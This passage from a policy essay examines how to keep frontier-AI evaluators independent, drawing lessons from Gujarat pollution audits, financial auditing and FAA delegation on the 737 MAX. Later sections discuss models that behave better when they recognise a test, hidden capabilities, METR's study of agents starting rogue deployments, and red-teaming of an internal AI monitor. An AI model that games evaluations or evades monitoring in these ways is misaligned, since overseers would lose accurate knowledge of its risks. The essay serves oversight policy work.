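The dirtiest plants made nearly all the cuts in pollution, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly rose. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where a plant exceeded a limit more than tenfold, but in under 10% of cases where it was less than 50% over. Honest reports therefore changed behaviour where they were likely to lead to a severe penalty. A truthful report on Heron may likewise achieve little if nobody acts on it.

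The researchers tentatively estimated that the reforms cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits worth $7,300. They warned that these figures rest on strong assumptions, and that auditors and the people checking them might collude over a longer period.

The researchers introduced the reforms as a package because there were too few plants to test them separately, so the experiment can't establish how much each one contributed. The accuracy bonus probably helped, because reported pollution jumped in the reformed group when the bonus began in the second year, but not in the old group. That comparison assumes nothing else changed for the reformed group at the same time. Duflo and colleagues doubted that higher fees alone would have done much, since unchecked auditors could have kept the extra money and carried on as before.

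Gujarat adopted random assignment and fixed fees statewide in 2015. According to *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a review by 3ie, which supported the study, officials were still checking the audit reports themselves in 2019, and nobody was repeating the measurements on site. The state was therefore running a weaker system than the one the researchers had tested. That could matter because, in the invented figures above, assignment without repeat checks still left a false report profitable.

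Repeat checks would also be harder for AI than for chimneys, where two competent laboratories should get similar readings. Two honest evaluators may get different results from Heron because one is better at elicitation. A bonus for matching the second result would give evaluators a reason to stick to familiar methods and avoid unusual attacks that might reveal new dangers. A recheck should therefore examine the evaluator's logs, prompts and budget as well as its result. If the second team finds a flaw that the first missed, these records can help show whether the first team was negligent or unlucky.

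### Credit ratings and financial audits

A similar conflict can arise among large, well-known firms, as it did when banks shopped for top ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Duflo and colleagues cite two studies that examine this conflict more closely.

Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. Griffin and Tang studied one agency's ratings of bundles of debt. The staff who monitored existing ratings were more accurate than the more business-oriented team that issued them, and the gap between the two predicted later downgrades. Neither study was a randomised experiment, so both are weaker evidence than the Gujarat experiment, but they are consistent with the idea that the prospect of more business encourages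 leniency.

Reputation can give evaluators a reason to be strict. A developer that wants to convince sceptical customers gains more from a strict evaluator's approval than from an unknown firm's. Even in Gujarat, Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more. They expect reputation to matter more in markets with only a few auditors, and frontier AI is such a market. But they conclude from recent American history that reputation is not enough without public oversight. A developer that expects a bad report can also choose not to commission one.

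In 2002, the US Congress strengthened oversight of financial auditors by putting those who audit public companies under the PCAOB. It decides who may audit such companies, investigates auditors and sets fines. It must inspect firms with at least 100 public clients every year and smaller ones at least every three years. By law it publishes a report on each inspection, as CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) explains.

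But companies still choose and pay their auditors. Three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial regulator, testified in favour of making companies change auditors regularly, but Congress didn't adopt the idea. The 2002 law therefore made a false report riskier but did little to reduce the value of repeat business.

Inspection reports show fewer audit failures, but it is hard to tell whether audits have improved or inspections have become gentler. In August 2026 the PCAOB published reports showing a striking improvement at the four largest firms, whose clients make up about 80% of the American stock market by value. An article on the CLS Blue Sky Blog questions the results because there is reason to suspect that inspectors are under pressure to overlook problems at those firms.

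Who runs the inspector also depends on politics. The Trump administration gave the PCAOB new leadership in February 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Audit Board Pressed to Redesign Oversight for AI, Fraud Risks* (2026). A public inspector of AI evaluators would itself need an outside check. For example, researchers could give it several evaluation reports containing deliberate errors and publish how many of the errors it caught.

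### Disclosure, cooling-off periods and AEF-1

The easiest reforms leave the developer free to choose and pay its evaluator. Brundage and colleagues would require evaluators to disclose their financial relationships with developers. Readers could then treat a report with more caution if, for instance, the evaluator earned half its income from the developer. Brundage and colleagues would also impose cooling-off periods, which make people wait before moving between a developer and an evaluator.

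Evaluators have also set minimum conditions for their own work, known as AEF-1. Conrad Stosz and colleagues drew them up in 2025 for the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators. AEF-1 bars people from evaluating a company if they or an immediate family member directly hold equity in it, a rule that Kalkar and colleagues endorse. Without such a rule, an evaluator with $500,000 of a developer's shares could lose money by reporting a flaw just before the company went public.

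Shared minimum conditions make it harder for a developer to play evaluators off against one another. If every respected evaluator refuses to work on worse terms, the developer has to accept the conditions or explain why it hired someone else. But a consulting firm that never agreed to AEF-1 can still take the job.

The larger weakness is that a ban on shareholding doesn't remove the evaluator's incentive to please the developer to win the next contract. The evaluator in the example owns no shares in Heron's developer and still gains $2.5 million from a false report. Refusing fees helps, but an evaluator funded by donations can still lose its access if the developer doesn't invite it back. Someone will also have to decide whether an auditor that relies on one developer's fees is financially independent under the Illinois law.

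Cooling-off periods also make qualified evaluators scarcer. If a biologist must wait a year after leaving OpenAI before evaluating any model, no evaluation organization can hire them for that work during that year. A narrower rule could stop the biologist from evaluating OpenAI's models but allow work on Google's. Evaluation also becomes a less attractive job if employees must wait before taking a better-paid post at a company they have tested, so evaluation organizations may have to offer higher salaries.

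### Insurers and taxpayers

An insurer that covers Heron loses money if the model causes harm, so it has a reason to hire an evaluator that will find problems. Brundage and colleagues propose creating demand for such insurance by having governments require frontier companies to carry explicit cover for AI risks when they bid for public contracts.

However, the insurer's financial interest ends at its policy limit. If the policy pays at most $1 billion, a 1-in-1,000 chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe costs the insurer only $1 million on average, a thousandth of the expected harm to society. The insurer may also exclude such risks from the policy, and Brundage and colleagues want governments to settle requests for these exclusions quickly. Insurers therefore have more reason to pay for tests of everyday failures, such as data leaks, than for tests of whether a model can help someone build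 biological weapons.

Public funding is better suited to catastrophic risks, because a government can pay to prevent harm that no insurer would cover. But a publicly funded evaluator depends on annual budgets, public pay scales and political favour, and may get little money. The Commerce Department's testing centre gets $10 million a year, even though the companies it tests want it to have more.

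Some bodies reduce that dependence by combining public and private money. Kalkar and colleagues point to the Health Effects Institute, which studies the health effects of air pollution. The US Environmental Protection Agency and the motor industry fund it jointly, but separate committees run and review the research independently of both. Drug companies have paid fees towards the FDA's reviews of their products since 1992, but the agency makes the decision. Industry money is less dangerous when the company can't choose the reviewer or withhold the fee because it dislikes the result.

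### Pooled fees and assigned evaluators

The most direct way to apply the lessons of Gujarat is to collect developers' fees in a common fund and have someone other than the developers assign the evaluators. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (September 28, 2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit private auditors, collect fees from companies that opt in, and assign an auditor to each job.

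In their proposal, Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh argue that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened federal agencies' independence and expertise. They therefore want private auditors to do the technical work under federal oversight. But a federal clearinghouse would decide who tests whom, and it would face the same political pressure as those agencies.

Voluntary participation is another weakness, because a developer that fears a strict auditor can stay out. Even under Gujarat's compulsory scheme, about three in ten plants in the experiment filed no audit report in a typical year, some because they disputed that the rules covered them.

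Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* also proposes a fund, but one run by an independent non-profit. This would partly address the antitrust concerns that arise when competitors pool their money. The non-profit could probably start sooner than a federal body, but without legal power to collect fees, it would depend on developers' willingness to keep paying.

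Kalkar and colleagues would require companies to pay in advance, according to how much work their models required, into a fund managed independently of both companies and evaluators. Qualified evaluators would bid for each job by submitting a test plan. The fund would reject inadequate plans before comparing prices, so that the cheapest bid could not win by leaving out the hard tests. A company could object to an evaluator's documented conflict of interest or lack of skill, but could not pick a replacement. The fund would pay evaluators for completing agreed stages, with no bonus for either a favourable result or a long list of failures.

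This system would be slower than a direct contract. If the fund took a week each to describe the job, collect bids and check for conflicts, half of Heron's six weeks would be gone before testing began. The fund could avoid the delay by assigning each developer an evaluator in advance, for several years at a time. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business. The evaluator would still have little reason to please the developer, as long as the developer could not renew or end the assignment.

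Matching evaluators to jobs is also harder than in Gujarat, where any certified auditor could measure the same few pollutants. A random draw might send a hacking specialist to test whether Heron can design a pathogen. The fund would have to draw from a separate list for each speciality. If a list has only two names, the draw is barely random, and a conflict of interest for one evaluator leaves only the other. A single fund also concentrates power, since a biased administrator could affect every evaluation in the country. Kalkar and colleagues would therefore require published assignment rules and an independent audit of the fund's accounts each year.

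They would also set aside part of the money for repeating evaluations, and neither the companies nor the original evaluator could block this work. The cost looks manageable. Kalkar and colleagues report that leading developers release a model about every two months, so five developers would release about 30 a year. Repeating a fifth of the evaluations would mean six rechecks, which would cost $12 million a year if each cost $2 million. That is more than the entire budget of the Commerce Department's testing centre but at most 6% of what Anthropic alone expects to invest each year in its partnership with Accenture. Developers could add random rechecks to their existing contracts without waiting for Congress to create a fund, if someone else chose which evaluations to repeat and who would repeat them.

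## What aviation shows about delegating checks to the manufacturer

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve an airliner's design before any airline can use it, but the manufacturer's employees do most of the checking. The FAA lets selected employees make many of the findings on its behalf. The evaluators now embedded at AI companies are in a similar position, though outside organisations employ them. Aviation has decades of experience with delegation, including a case where it went badly wrong.

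### How the FAA certifies an aircraft

A manufacturer with a new aircraft design applies to the FAA for a type certificate. The manufacturer has to show, through analysis, inspections and tests, that the design meets the applicable safety rules, and the FAA has to find that it does. Each aircraft built to the design then needs its own airworthiness certificate, which is meant to catch any that don't match the approved design.

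The FAA has delegated some of this work for more than 50 years, and aviation authorities in other countries do the same. The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) gives two reasons. The agency has too few staff to do everything itself, and a manufacturer's engineers know their own product better. The current arrangement, called Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), dates from 2005 and works as follows:

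1. The FAA authorises a company such as Boeing to carry out certain functions for it.
2. The company forms a unit of its own employees, here called delegates. Boeing still pays them, but in this work they represent the FAA.
3. For each project, the FAA decides which tasks to delegate. It is supposed to hand over well-understood, low-risk designs and keep anything new or critical to safety.
4. The company's engineers produce the evidence, and the delegates judge whether it satisfies the rules.
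5. The FAA reviews the delegates' work, concentrating on the greatest risks, and issues the certificate if the design meets the minimum standards.

The division of tasks between regulator and manufacturer can change during a project. For the 737 MAX, the FAA delegated 28 of 87 tasks to Boeing in 2013, but had delegated 79 of 91 by November 2016, four months before it approved the aircraft. In 2018, four American manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification activities for their own aircraft. According to a statement that the Senate Commerce Committee published, a law passed that year required the FAA to delegate a finding to Boeing's unit unless the FAA could prove a need to keep it.

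Gates (2021) reported in *Watchdog highlights ‘weaknesses’ in FAA oversight, urges further reform* that the FAA's Boeing office, which supervised this work, had only 47 staff, including 25 engineers and technical project managers. Boeing's unit had 1,500 people, or 60 for each FAA engineer or technical project manager.

### What the FAA did not know about MCAS

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing the 346 people on board. Each time, a faulty sensor set off the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down until the pilots lost control. Boeing had added MCAS because the MAX's larger engines made it less stable in some conditions. The software relied on only one of the two sensors that measure the wing's angle to the oncoming air.

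The Transportation Department's Office of Inspector General found in 2021 that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process. Even so, the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash.

Boeing had reasons to avoid drawing attention to MCAS. At a 2013 meeting, its staff planned to describe MCAS as an addition to existing software, because calling it new might bring "a greater certification and training impact". A delegate agreed to the plan. Neither Boeing nor the FAA classified MCAS as critical to safety, a classification that would have brought closer scrutiny.

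Several delegates knew about the dangers of MCAS. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and described the result as "catastrophic". Under federal guidance, designers assume that a pilot will respond within four seconds. At least four delegates knew about the test, and the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. In 2015 a delegate asked whether a single failed sensor could set off MCAS. In 2016 a delegate raised concerns about faulty readings and repeated activation, but colleagues dismissed the concerns and they never reached the FAA.

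Not all of these omissions broke FAA rules. People at Boeing had noticed the fault years before it killed anyone, as supporters of delegation would hope, but nothing required them to tell the regulator.

In March 2016 Boeing gave MCAS more power to move the aircraft's tail at low speeds, without redoing its analysis of what would happen if the system failed. Within hours, it asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The officials who approved the request didn't know about the redesign. Gates reports that the FAA's own test pilots did know by that summer, and that Boeing had mentioned the change to other FAA staff but played it down. The FAA was therefore partly at fault, because what some of its staff knew did not reach the officials making the decisions.

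After the first MAX crash, the FAA re-examined Boeing's safety assessment and concluded in a report that an independent reviewer could not have fully understood from it how MCAS worked. FAA managers were still considering the report when the second aircraft crashed. Before approving the MAX, the agency could have given the assessment to an engineer from outside the project and asked them to explain the system, which would have taken very little effort.

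### How schedule pressure reached the delegates

Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training for pilots moving to the MAX from the previous 737. Southwest had ordered 200 and could buy another 191, so the requirement would have cost Boeing at least $200 million, and nearly $400 million if Southwest bought them all. Boeing managers kept a countdown clock in their conference room to remind staff of the schedule.

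In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the delegates who responded said they had perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Gates adds that the inspector general found documented cases of managers pressing for approval without leaving enough time for review. Some delegates also had conflicting duties. One told the Senate Commerce Committee that he had to test engines for the FAA while also preparing them to pass.

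Moving the work into government would not have removed the pressure. The House committee found that FAA managers had overruled their own specialists in Boeing's favour, over a rudder cable on the MAX and lightning protection on another airliner, the 787. A separate Senate Commerce Committee investigation found that even after the crashes, Boeing inappropriately influenced the simulator tests of pilots' reactions that the FAA ran before letting the MAX fly again.

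Democratic staff wrote the House report, and its language is harsh. But the inspector general's audit supports its two most important points, that the FAA misunderstood MCAS and that Boeing's delegates were not independent enough.

### Certifying a change to an old aircraft

Boeing applied to amend the 737's type certificate, which the FAA had first approved in 1967, instead of seeking a new one for the MAX. The MAX became the twelfth variation on that design. Reviewing only the changes is usually sensible, because re-examining a part that has worked for decades reveals little. But the review then depends heavily on who decides which changes are significant. The FAA left that decision to Boeing, which did not list MCAS among them, so the FAA did not focus on it.

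The MAX also kept some outdated features. Since 1982, newly certified airliners have commonly had a central alerting system that helps pilots decide which of several warnings to deal with first. The FAA accepted Boeing's argument that installing one on the MAX would be impractical and too expensive. Such a system might have reduced the confusion in the cockpits of the two planes that crashed.

The DOT Office of Inspector General recommended updating the rule on changed aircraft to deal with new technology and with exceptions like this one, and it still lists the recommendation as open. AI law will need a similar rule, since a developer could call a far more capable version of Heron an update.

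### The 2020 law and Boeing's powers since

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, and the FAA to approve each employee who acts on its behalf. According to Fierce Electronics' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*, it also allows larger fines for pressuring these employees. Boeing had paid a total of $1.21 million to settle two cases involving alleged pressure, less than 1% of what simulator training could have cost it under the Southwest contract.

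The law also required an expert panel to examine delegation. The panel made 53 recommendations, 44 of them to Boeing, and the FAA agreed with them all, according to its *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024).

In 2019 the FAA took back from Boeing the power to issue airworthiness certificates for new 737 MAX planes, and in 2022 it did the same for the 787 because of production faults. In January 2024 a panel still blew out of a new MAX 9 in mid-air, because of a defect that FAA certification at the end of production had not prevented.

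In October 2024, the DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA’s Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024) found those processes ineffective. One reason, according to AIN's *DOT IG* (2024), was that the FAA did not use data to decide what to audit.

In a useful experiment that began in September 2025, the FAA and Boeing issued airworthiness certificates for the two models in alternate weeks. Their findings were comparable over eight months, and in July 2026 the FAA gave Boeing back the power to certify every new MAX and 787, according to Shepardson (2026), in *FAA restores Boeing authority to certify 737 MAX, 787 planes*. The agency's head said government inspectors could now concentrate on finding defects earlier in manufacturing, according to Funk (2026), in *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*. That seems a better use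 of their time after the panel accident.

The experiment is reasonable evidence that Boeing's staff catch ordinary production faults about as well as the government's do. But eight months may be too short to include a rare fault, and the comparison would not reveal faults that both groups missed. The experiment also could not test whether delegates can be trusted to judge a design, which matters because MCAS was a design failure that even a perfectly built MAX would have had.

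The FAA has kept more of the work of reviewing designs. It approved the MAX-7, a shortened version of aircraft already in service, on August 3, 2026, after almost a decade. The FAA (2026) says it performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, safety assessments and human factors, and required design changes, so some of those years went into fixing the aircraft. But AI developers release models so often that even a small fraction of that delay would disrupt their plans.

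### The safety record and how aviation learns

The best argument for delegation is that flying in the United States is very safe. The House report cites FAA figures showing that deaths per 100 million passengers fell by 95% over the two decades to 2018. From 2010 to 2018, American airlines had one passenger death while flying more than 10 million flights a year. Manufacturers' employees did much of the certification work throughout that period.

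Delegation is thus compatible with very high safety, though we can't tell from the record how much delegation contributed. The figures also exclude the two MAX crashes, because the airlines were Indonesian and Ethiopian. The House committee thought the good record had made Boeing and the FAA complacent.

Aviation also depends heavily on what people learn after an aircraft enters service. American pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers can confidentially report mistakes and near misses to a system run by NASA. The FAA generally does not penalise people for unintentional violations that they report promptly, so they have a reason to speak up before anyone is hurt.

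The National Transportation Safety Board, which is independent of the FAA and can criticise it, investigates accidents and serious incidents. After a battery fire on a 787 in 2013, the board found that Boeing's safety assessment was incomplete and that the FAA had failed to notice.

A report is only useful if it includes the right details. The day before the Indonesian crash, MCAS malfunctioned on the same aircraft. A third pilot, who happened to be travelling in the cockpit, told the crew which switches would cut the power to the part that MCAS was moving, and they landed safely. The captain recorded the warnings but not that the crew had used the switches. The next day's crew faced the same fault without knowing what had solved it.

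The incident reports that California's SB 53 requires are a start on such a system for AI, but the law creates no independent body to investigate the incidents. An investigator might also struggle to link an attack to a particular model without the kind of evidence that wreckage and flight recordings provide after a crash.

### What embedded evaluators could borrow

Embedded evaluators have an advantage over Boeing's delegates because the developer can't promote or dismiss them directly, although their employer may still want the developer's business. They should also have to report what they find to a named authority outside the company. If Heron gets out of its test environment, the evaluator should have to report the escape within a day, even if the developer's engineers consider it harmless. The same duty should apply when the developer gives Heron new tools after the evaluation, since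 Boeing strengthened MCAS without repeating its failure analysis.

An outside body should also decide which of Heron's features are new or dangerous enough for closer review, and it needs enough specialists to question the evaluators' work. Each year, it could survey the evaluators anonymously about pressure from the developer and publish the results. Boeing's survey reached Congress only because a whistleblower handed it over. For routine tests, the body could have the developer and an outside team take turns and compare results.

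Aviation's written engineering standards are much harder to copy. A Boeing delegate can compare a pilot's ten-second reaction with the assumed four seconds and see that something is wrong. An evaluator at an AI company has no agreed figure for how much help with a pathogen is too much, or for how many failed attempts to elicit a capability are enough to conclude that the model lacks it. The result therefore depends more on the evaluator's judgement, which gives the developer more room to influence it.

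The FAA's principle is to delegate only what engineers understand well. Applied to AI, it divides the work much as Stein and colleagues proposed, with embedded evaluators running routine tests and a public body running the most critical ones. But the FAA already had this principle when it delegated 79 of the MAX's 91 tasks, so a law for AI would need to name the tests that the public body may not delegate.

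## What access evaluators need and how they get it

The FAA had the legal power to reject the 737 MAX, but it didn't know enough about MCAS to use that power well. AI evaluators can end up in the same position, whether they work for a private firm or a government. How much they can learn about Heron depends on what its developer lets them see. More access usually helps them reach better answers, but it also gives a careless or dishonest evaluator more to leak.

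### From a chat window to staff interviews

With the simplest form of access, evaluators use the finished product as customers will. They can test whether an ordinary user could get dangerous help from Heron, but not how much help it could give if someone bypassed its safeguards. Suppose an evaluator asks 100 questions about pathogens, and Heron refuses 92 and gets 6 of the other 8 right. If it had answered them all, its score could have been anything from 6% to 98%. Usage limits may also keep testers from collecting enough answers for a reliable statistic (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026, *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*). This form of access leaks very little, since customers will soon have it too.

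A version with fewer safeguards shows what Heron can do when it doesn't refuse. If this version gets 70 of the 100 questions right, the evaluator knows that Heron is capable and that its refusals are the public's main protection. A criminal would also most want to steal this version, because it needs no jailbreak. Charnock and colleagues warn that a malicious evaluator could use it to help with a cyberattack, and that anyone who can examine the safety filters learns where they are weak.

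Most frontier models also work through a problem in writing before they answer, and this chain of thought can help explain a failure. If Heron fails a hacking task, its reasoning may show that it misunderstood the network, that the evaluator's own software crashed, or that it decided to stop. Only the misunderstanding is evidence of a limit on its ability. The written reasoning is an incomplete record of what happens inside the model, so a lack of suspicious thoughts in it proves little. Companies usually show customers only a summary, partly because rivals can train their own models on the full reasoning.

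Some evaluators can also examine the model's internals, starting with the probability it gives to each possible next token. Suppose a dangerous answer is only three tokens long, which is unrealistically short, and Heron gives those tokens probabilities of 10%, 5% and 2%. The chance of the full answer is the product of these, or 1 in 10,000. An evaluator who could only ask questions would need about 30,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing the answer once, while one who can read the probabilities can calculate the figure without seeing the answer at all. Other wordings of the same information have their own probabilities, so the total chance that Heron reveals it is higher.

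Full access to a model's internals includes its activations (the numbers the network computes as it runs) and the ability to train it further. Apollo Research (2026), an evaluator that specialises in deceptive behaviour, wants such access because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in use. Further training can also reveal hidden abilities. If a few hours of training make Heron good at a hacking task it had always failed, the earlier failures were poor evidence of safety.

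These tools are the riskiest to share. Charnock and colleagues cite research in which outsiders worked out details of a model's architecture from its token probabilities alone. Full access could let someone tamper with the model or steal its weights. But the developer can keep the weights on its own servers and let evaluators run approved operations through a controlled connection, so evaluators don't need a copy.

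Finally, evaluators can read company records and talk to staff to assess whether the company would notice if Heron misbehaved and how it would respond. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures as on the model. In October 2026 METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, a safety organisation, had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal system for monitoring its AI. They found several new vulnerabilities that questioning a model would not have revealed. However, the records may include training methods and security plans, and an evaluator who works for several developers could unintentionally carry know-how from one to another.

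Evaluators need time to use all of this access. Permission to retrain Heron is of little use to an evaluator who has no time to test the result. Charnock and colleagues found that the time evaluators had before release ranged from none to more than 20 business days. Apollo Research and AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model.

### The EU Code of Practice

Developers can sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories whose models could cause large-scale harm must have qualified independent evaluators test those models, in addition to doing their own tests, and must give the evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time.

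Under the Code, a developer may do without outside evaluators if its model is about as safe as, or safer than, an earlier model whose risk is known to be acceptable. It may also do without them if it can't find qualified ones despite an early search, such as a public call open for 20 business days, but it must then account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

Both exceptions are reasonable, since repeating every test for a small update would waste scarce evaluators' time, and a developer can't hire evaluators if none are available. But when there is a shortage of evaluators, even a very capable new model can legally reach the market without an outside test. A call for evaluators lasting 20 business days would also use four of the six weeks before Heron's release, so the developer would have to start looking before it finished training.

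The Code is vague about what evaluators should receive. According to Charnock and colleagues, "appropriate" can mean best practice, the state of the art, or more innovative methods, but the Code doesn't define these in practice. They propose three access levels to fill the gap:

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Matching phrase in the Code | When it might be enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
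| AL1 | Questions and answers ("black-box") | Minimal | Best practice | A minor update or a low-risk model |
| AL2 | Some internals, such as token probabilities ("grey-box") | Substantial | State of the art | A significant jump in capability |
| AL3 | Full internals, including further training ("white-box") | Comprehensive | More innovative | A step-change in capability, or a release that depends on the result |

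This is the researchers' reading of the Code, and they expect the standards may change. This reading would let a developer describe very limited access as best practice. The same label can also cover very different kinds of access. Black-box access, for example, can mean access to the public product or to a version that doesn't refuse requests and shows its full reasoning. An evaluator's report should therefore state both the access level and what the team received.

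### Four levels of assurance

Outsiders can't judge how far to trust an auditor's conclusion just from knowing that the auditor had good access, so Brundage and colleagues proposed a separate scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly draw conclusions about one system. At the higher levels, they assume less and examine the whole company. At AAL-4, they could rule out any significant deception by the company.

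When Brundage and colleagues published the scale in January 2026, AAL-1 was the highest level anyone was achieving. They recommended AAL-1 as the starting point for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. At AAL-2, evaluators see more non-public information and rely less on the company's word. AAL-3 and AAL-4 were not yet feasible, for technical and organisational reasons, so Brundage and colleagues asked for research funding and early trials.

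Suppose Heron's developer says it followed its safety policy in every training run. At a low assurance level, an auditor might have to accept this. In a more demanding audit, the auditor would compare the statement with computing records and question the staff who ran the training. To rule out deception, as AAL-4 requires, the auditor would also need to know that the records were genuine and that the company had no secret training runs. No auditor could honestly guarantee this today, so no audit could meet a legal requirement for AAL-4.

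### What four companies let METR publish

METR moved towards assessing whole companies in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought. They also shared non-public information about the models' abilities and how staff used and monitored AI.

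METR investigated whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents could plausibly start small ones but could not make them highly robust against security measures. It expected this to become easier within months.

After receiving a private report, each company decided which of its non-public information could appear in the public one. METR controlled the rest of the wording, and the companies could not veto publication. They received a draft a week in advance, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments. Some earlier agreements gave METR less independence because they required a company to approve its reports.

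The terms still favoured the companies. Any company could leave without the public finding out if it did so before approving any disclosures, so readers cannot tell whether a fifth company joined, disliked its private report and left. METR also mentioned redactions only when it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions.

METR said it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, because it depends on good working relationships with them. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months in 2026, so it needed the companies for access, not money. A legal right to access would let an evaluator be blunter without fear of being shut out next time.

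### What Anthropic redacted

From August to October 2026, METR studied whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment but received free tokens from Anthropic.

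METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 times or 3 times.

Although Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence, METR published a table showing which important items it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the redacted information. Outsiders therefore know roughly what is missing, but they can't recalculate the result.

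Access to the private version of Anthropic's August risk report exposed a problem with the public one. Publicly, the company acknowledged a large speed-up from AI, though "not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company privately put its central estimate just below two and thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

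The public statement was consistent with the central estimate, but readers could equally have taken it to mean 1.3 or 1.97. Anthropic said privately that its estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but the public version still understated how close the company might be to a worrying level. METR thought Anthropic's models had plausibly already crossed an early-warning threshold. An evaluator with only the public report could not have found the discrepancy. Anthropic also let METR publish the criticism, which counts in favour of the arrangement.

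A smaller METR review of another part of the same risk report had different terms. For their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) read only the company's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions. But even an unused veto can make a reviewer more cautious, so they were right to disclose it.

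On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises the choice of assessors but argues that the programme gives them less than the employee-level access promised in September.

OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). A delay makes sense for a jailbreak that criminals could copy, but it needs a limit. Security researchers often give software companies 90 days. If an evaluator found a flaw two weeks before Heron's release and waited that long, customers would learn about it 11 weeks after they started using the model. The evaluator could instead announce immediately that it had found a serious flaw and publish the details later.

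### Protecting both sides' secrets

Security is a good reason to control access, but a developer can also use it as an excuse to refuse. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) try to identify the specific risks behind this general concern and propose remedies in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a report for the British defence and security think tank RUSI. They wrote it after workshops and consultations with 39 experts from AI companies, evaluators and other organisations.

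They identify seven security risks:

- theft of the model
- reconstruction of its capabilities
- tampering with it
- bypassing its safeguards
- accidental exposure of sensitive material
- stolen login details
- access that continues after the evaluation has ended

Any of these could eventually help someone use the model as a weapon. The paper then rates how severe each risk is for six types of access, from simple queries to training data and the computers that run the model. For each risk, it suggests technical, procedural or contractual protections and assigns responsibility to the developer, the evaluator or both.

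For example, if an evaluator needs Heron's activations for two weeks, the developer could keep the weights on its own servers, allow only the necessary operations, log every command and close the account on day 15. The evaluator would protect its login details. If the evaluator only needs to ask Heron questions, the developer has no reason to demand such heavy precautions. Hurel and colleagues also want the industry to agree on names for levels of access, adopt shared security standards and update them as threats change.

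Google supported the project, and the severity ratings reflect experts' judgement, not a count of actual leaks. But attackers do target evaluators. In 2026 attackers stole a key that METR used for public models, and later probed its systems. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information in either incident.

Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) point out in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that evaluators also have secrets. If Heron's developer sees the test questions, it can train the model to answer them. Sending the weights to the evaluator instead would keep the questions private but expose the model.

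AVERI, the auditing institute where Brundage works, avoided both in a test of Google's Gemini. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes the method:

1. AVERI and Google approved the code for the test, and the hardware confirmed that it would run that code.
2. The encrypted questions and the model's weights went into a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer that keeps its contents hidden even from the computer's owner.
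3. AVERI alone decrypted and graded the answers, so Google never saw the questions and AVERI never saw the weights.

Singapore's AI safety institute used its own secret questions in a separate evaluation. AVERI gave Google a confidential report and published no safety score, so the public learned little about Gemini from the trial, but it is evidence that the method works on a small scale. Charnock and colleagues note that secure enclaves still need everyone online at the same time, and that such privacy tools must become more efficient before developers can rely on them for large tests. For now, these tools suit a fixed list of questions better than weeks of elicitation.

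### Tests that reached real systems

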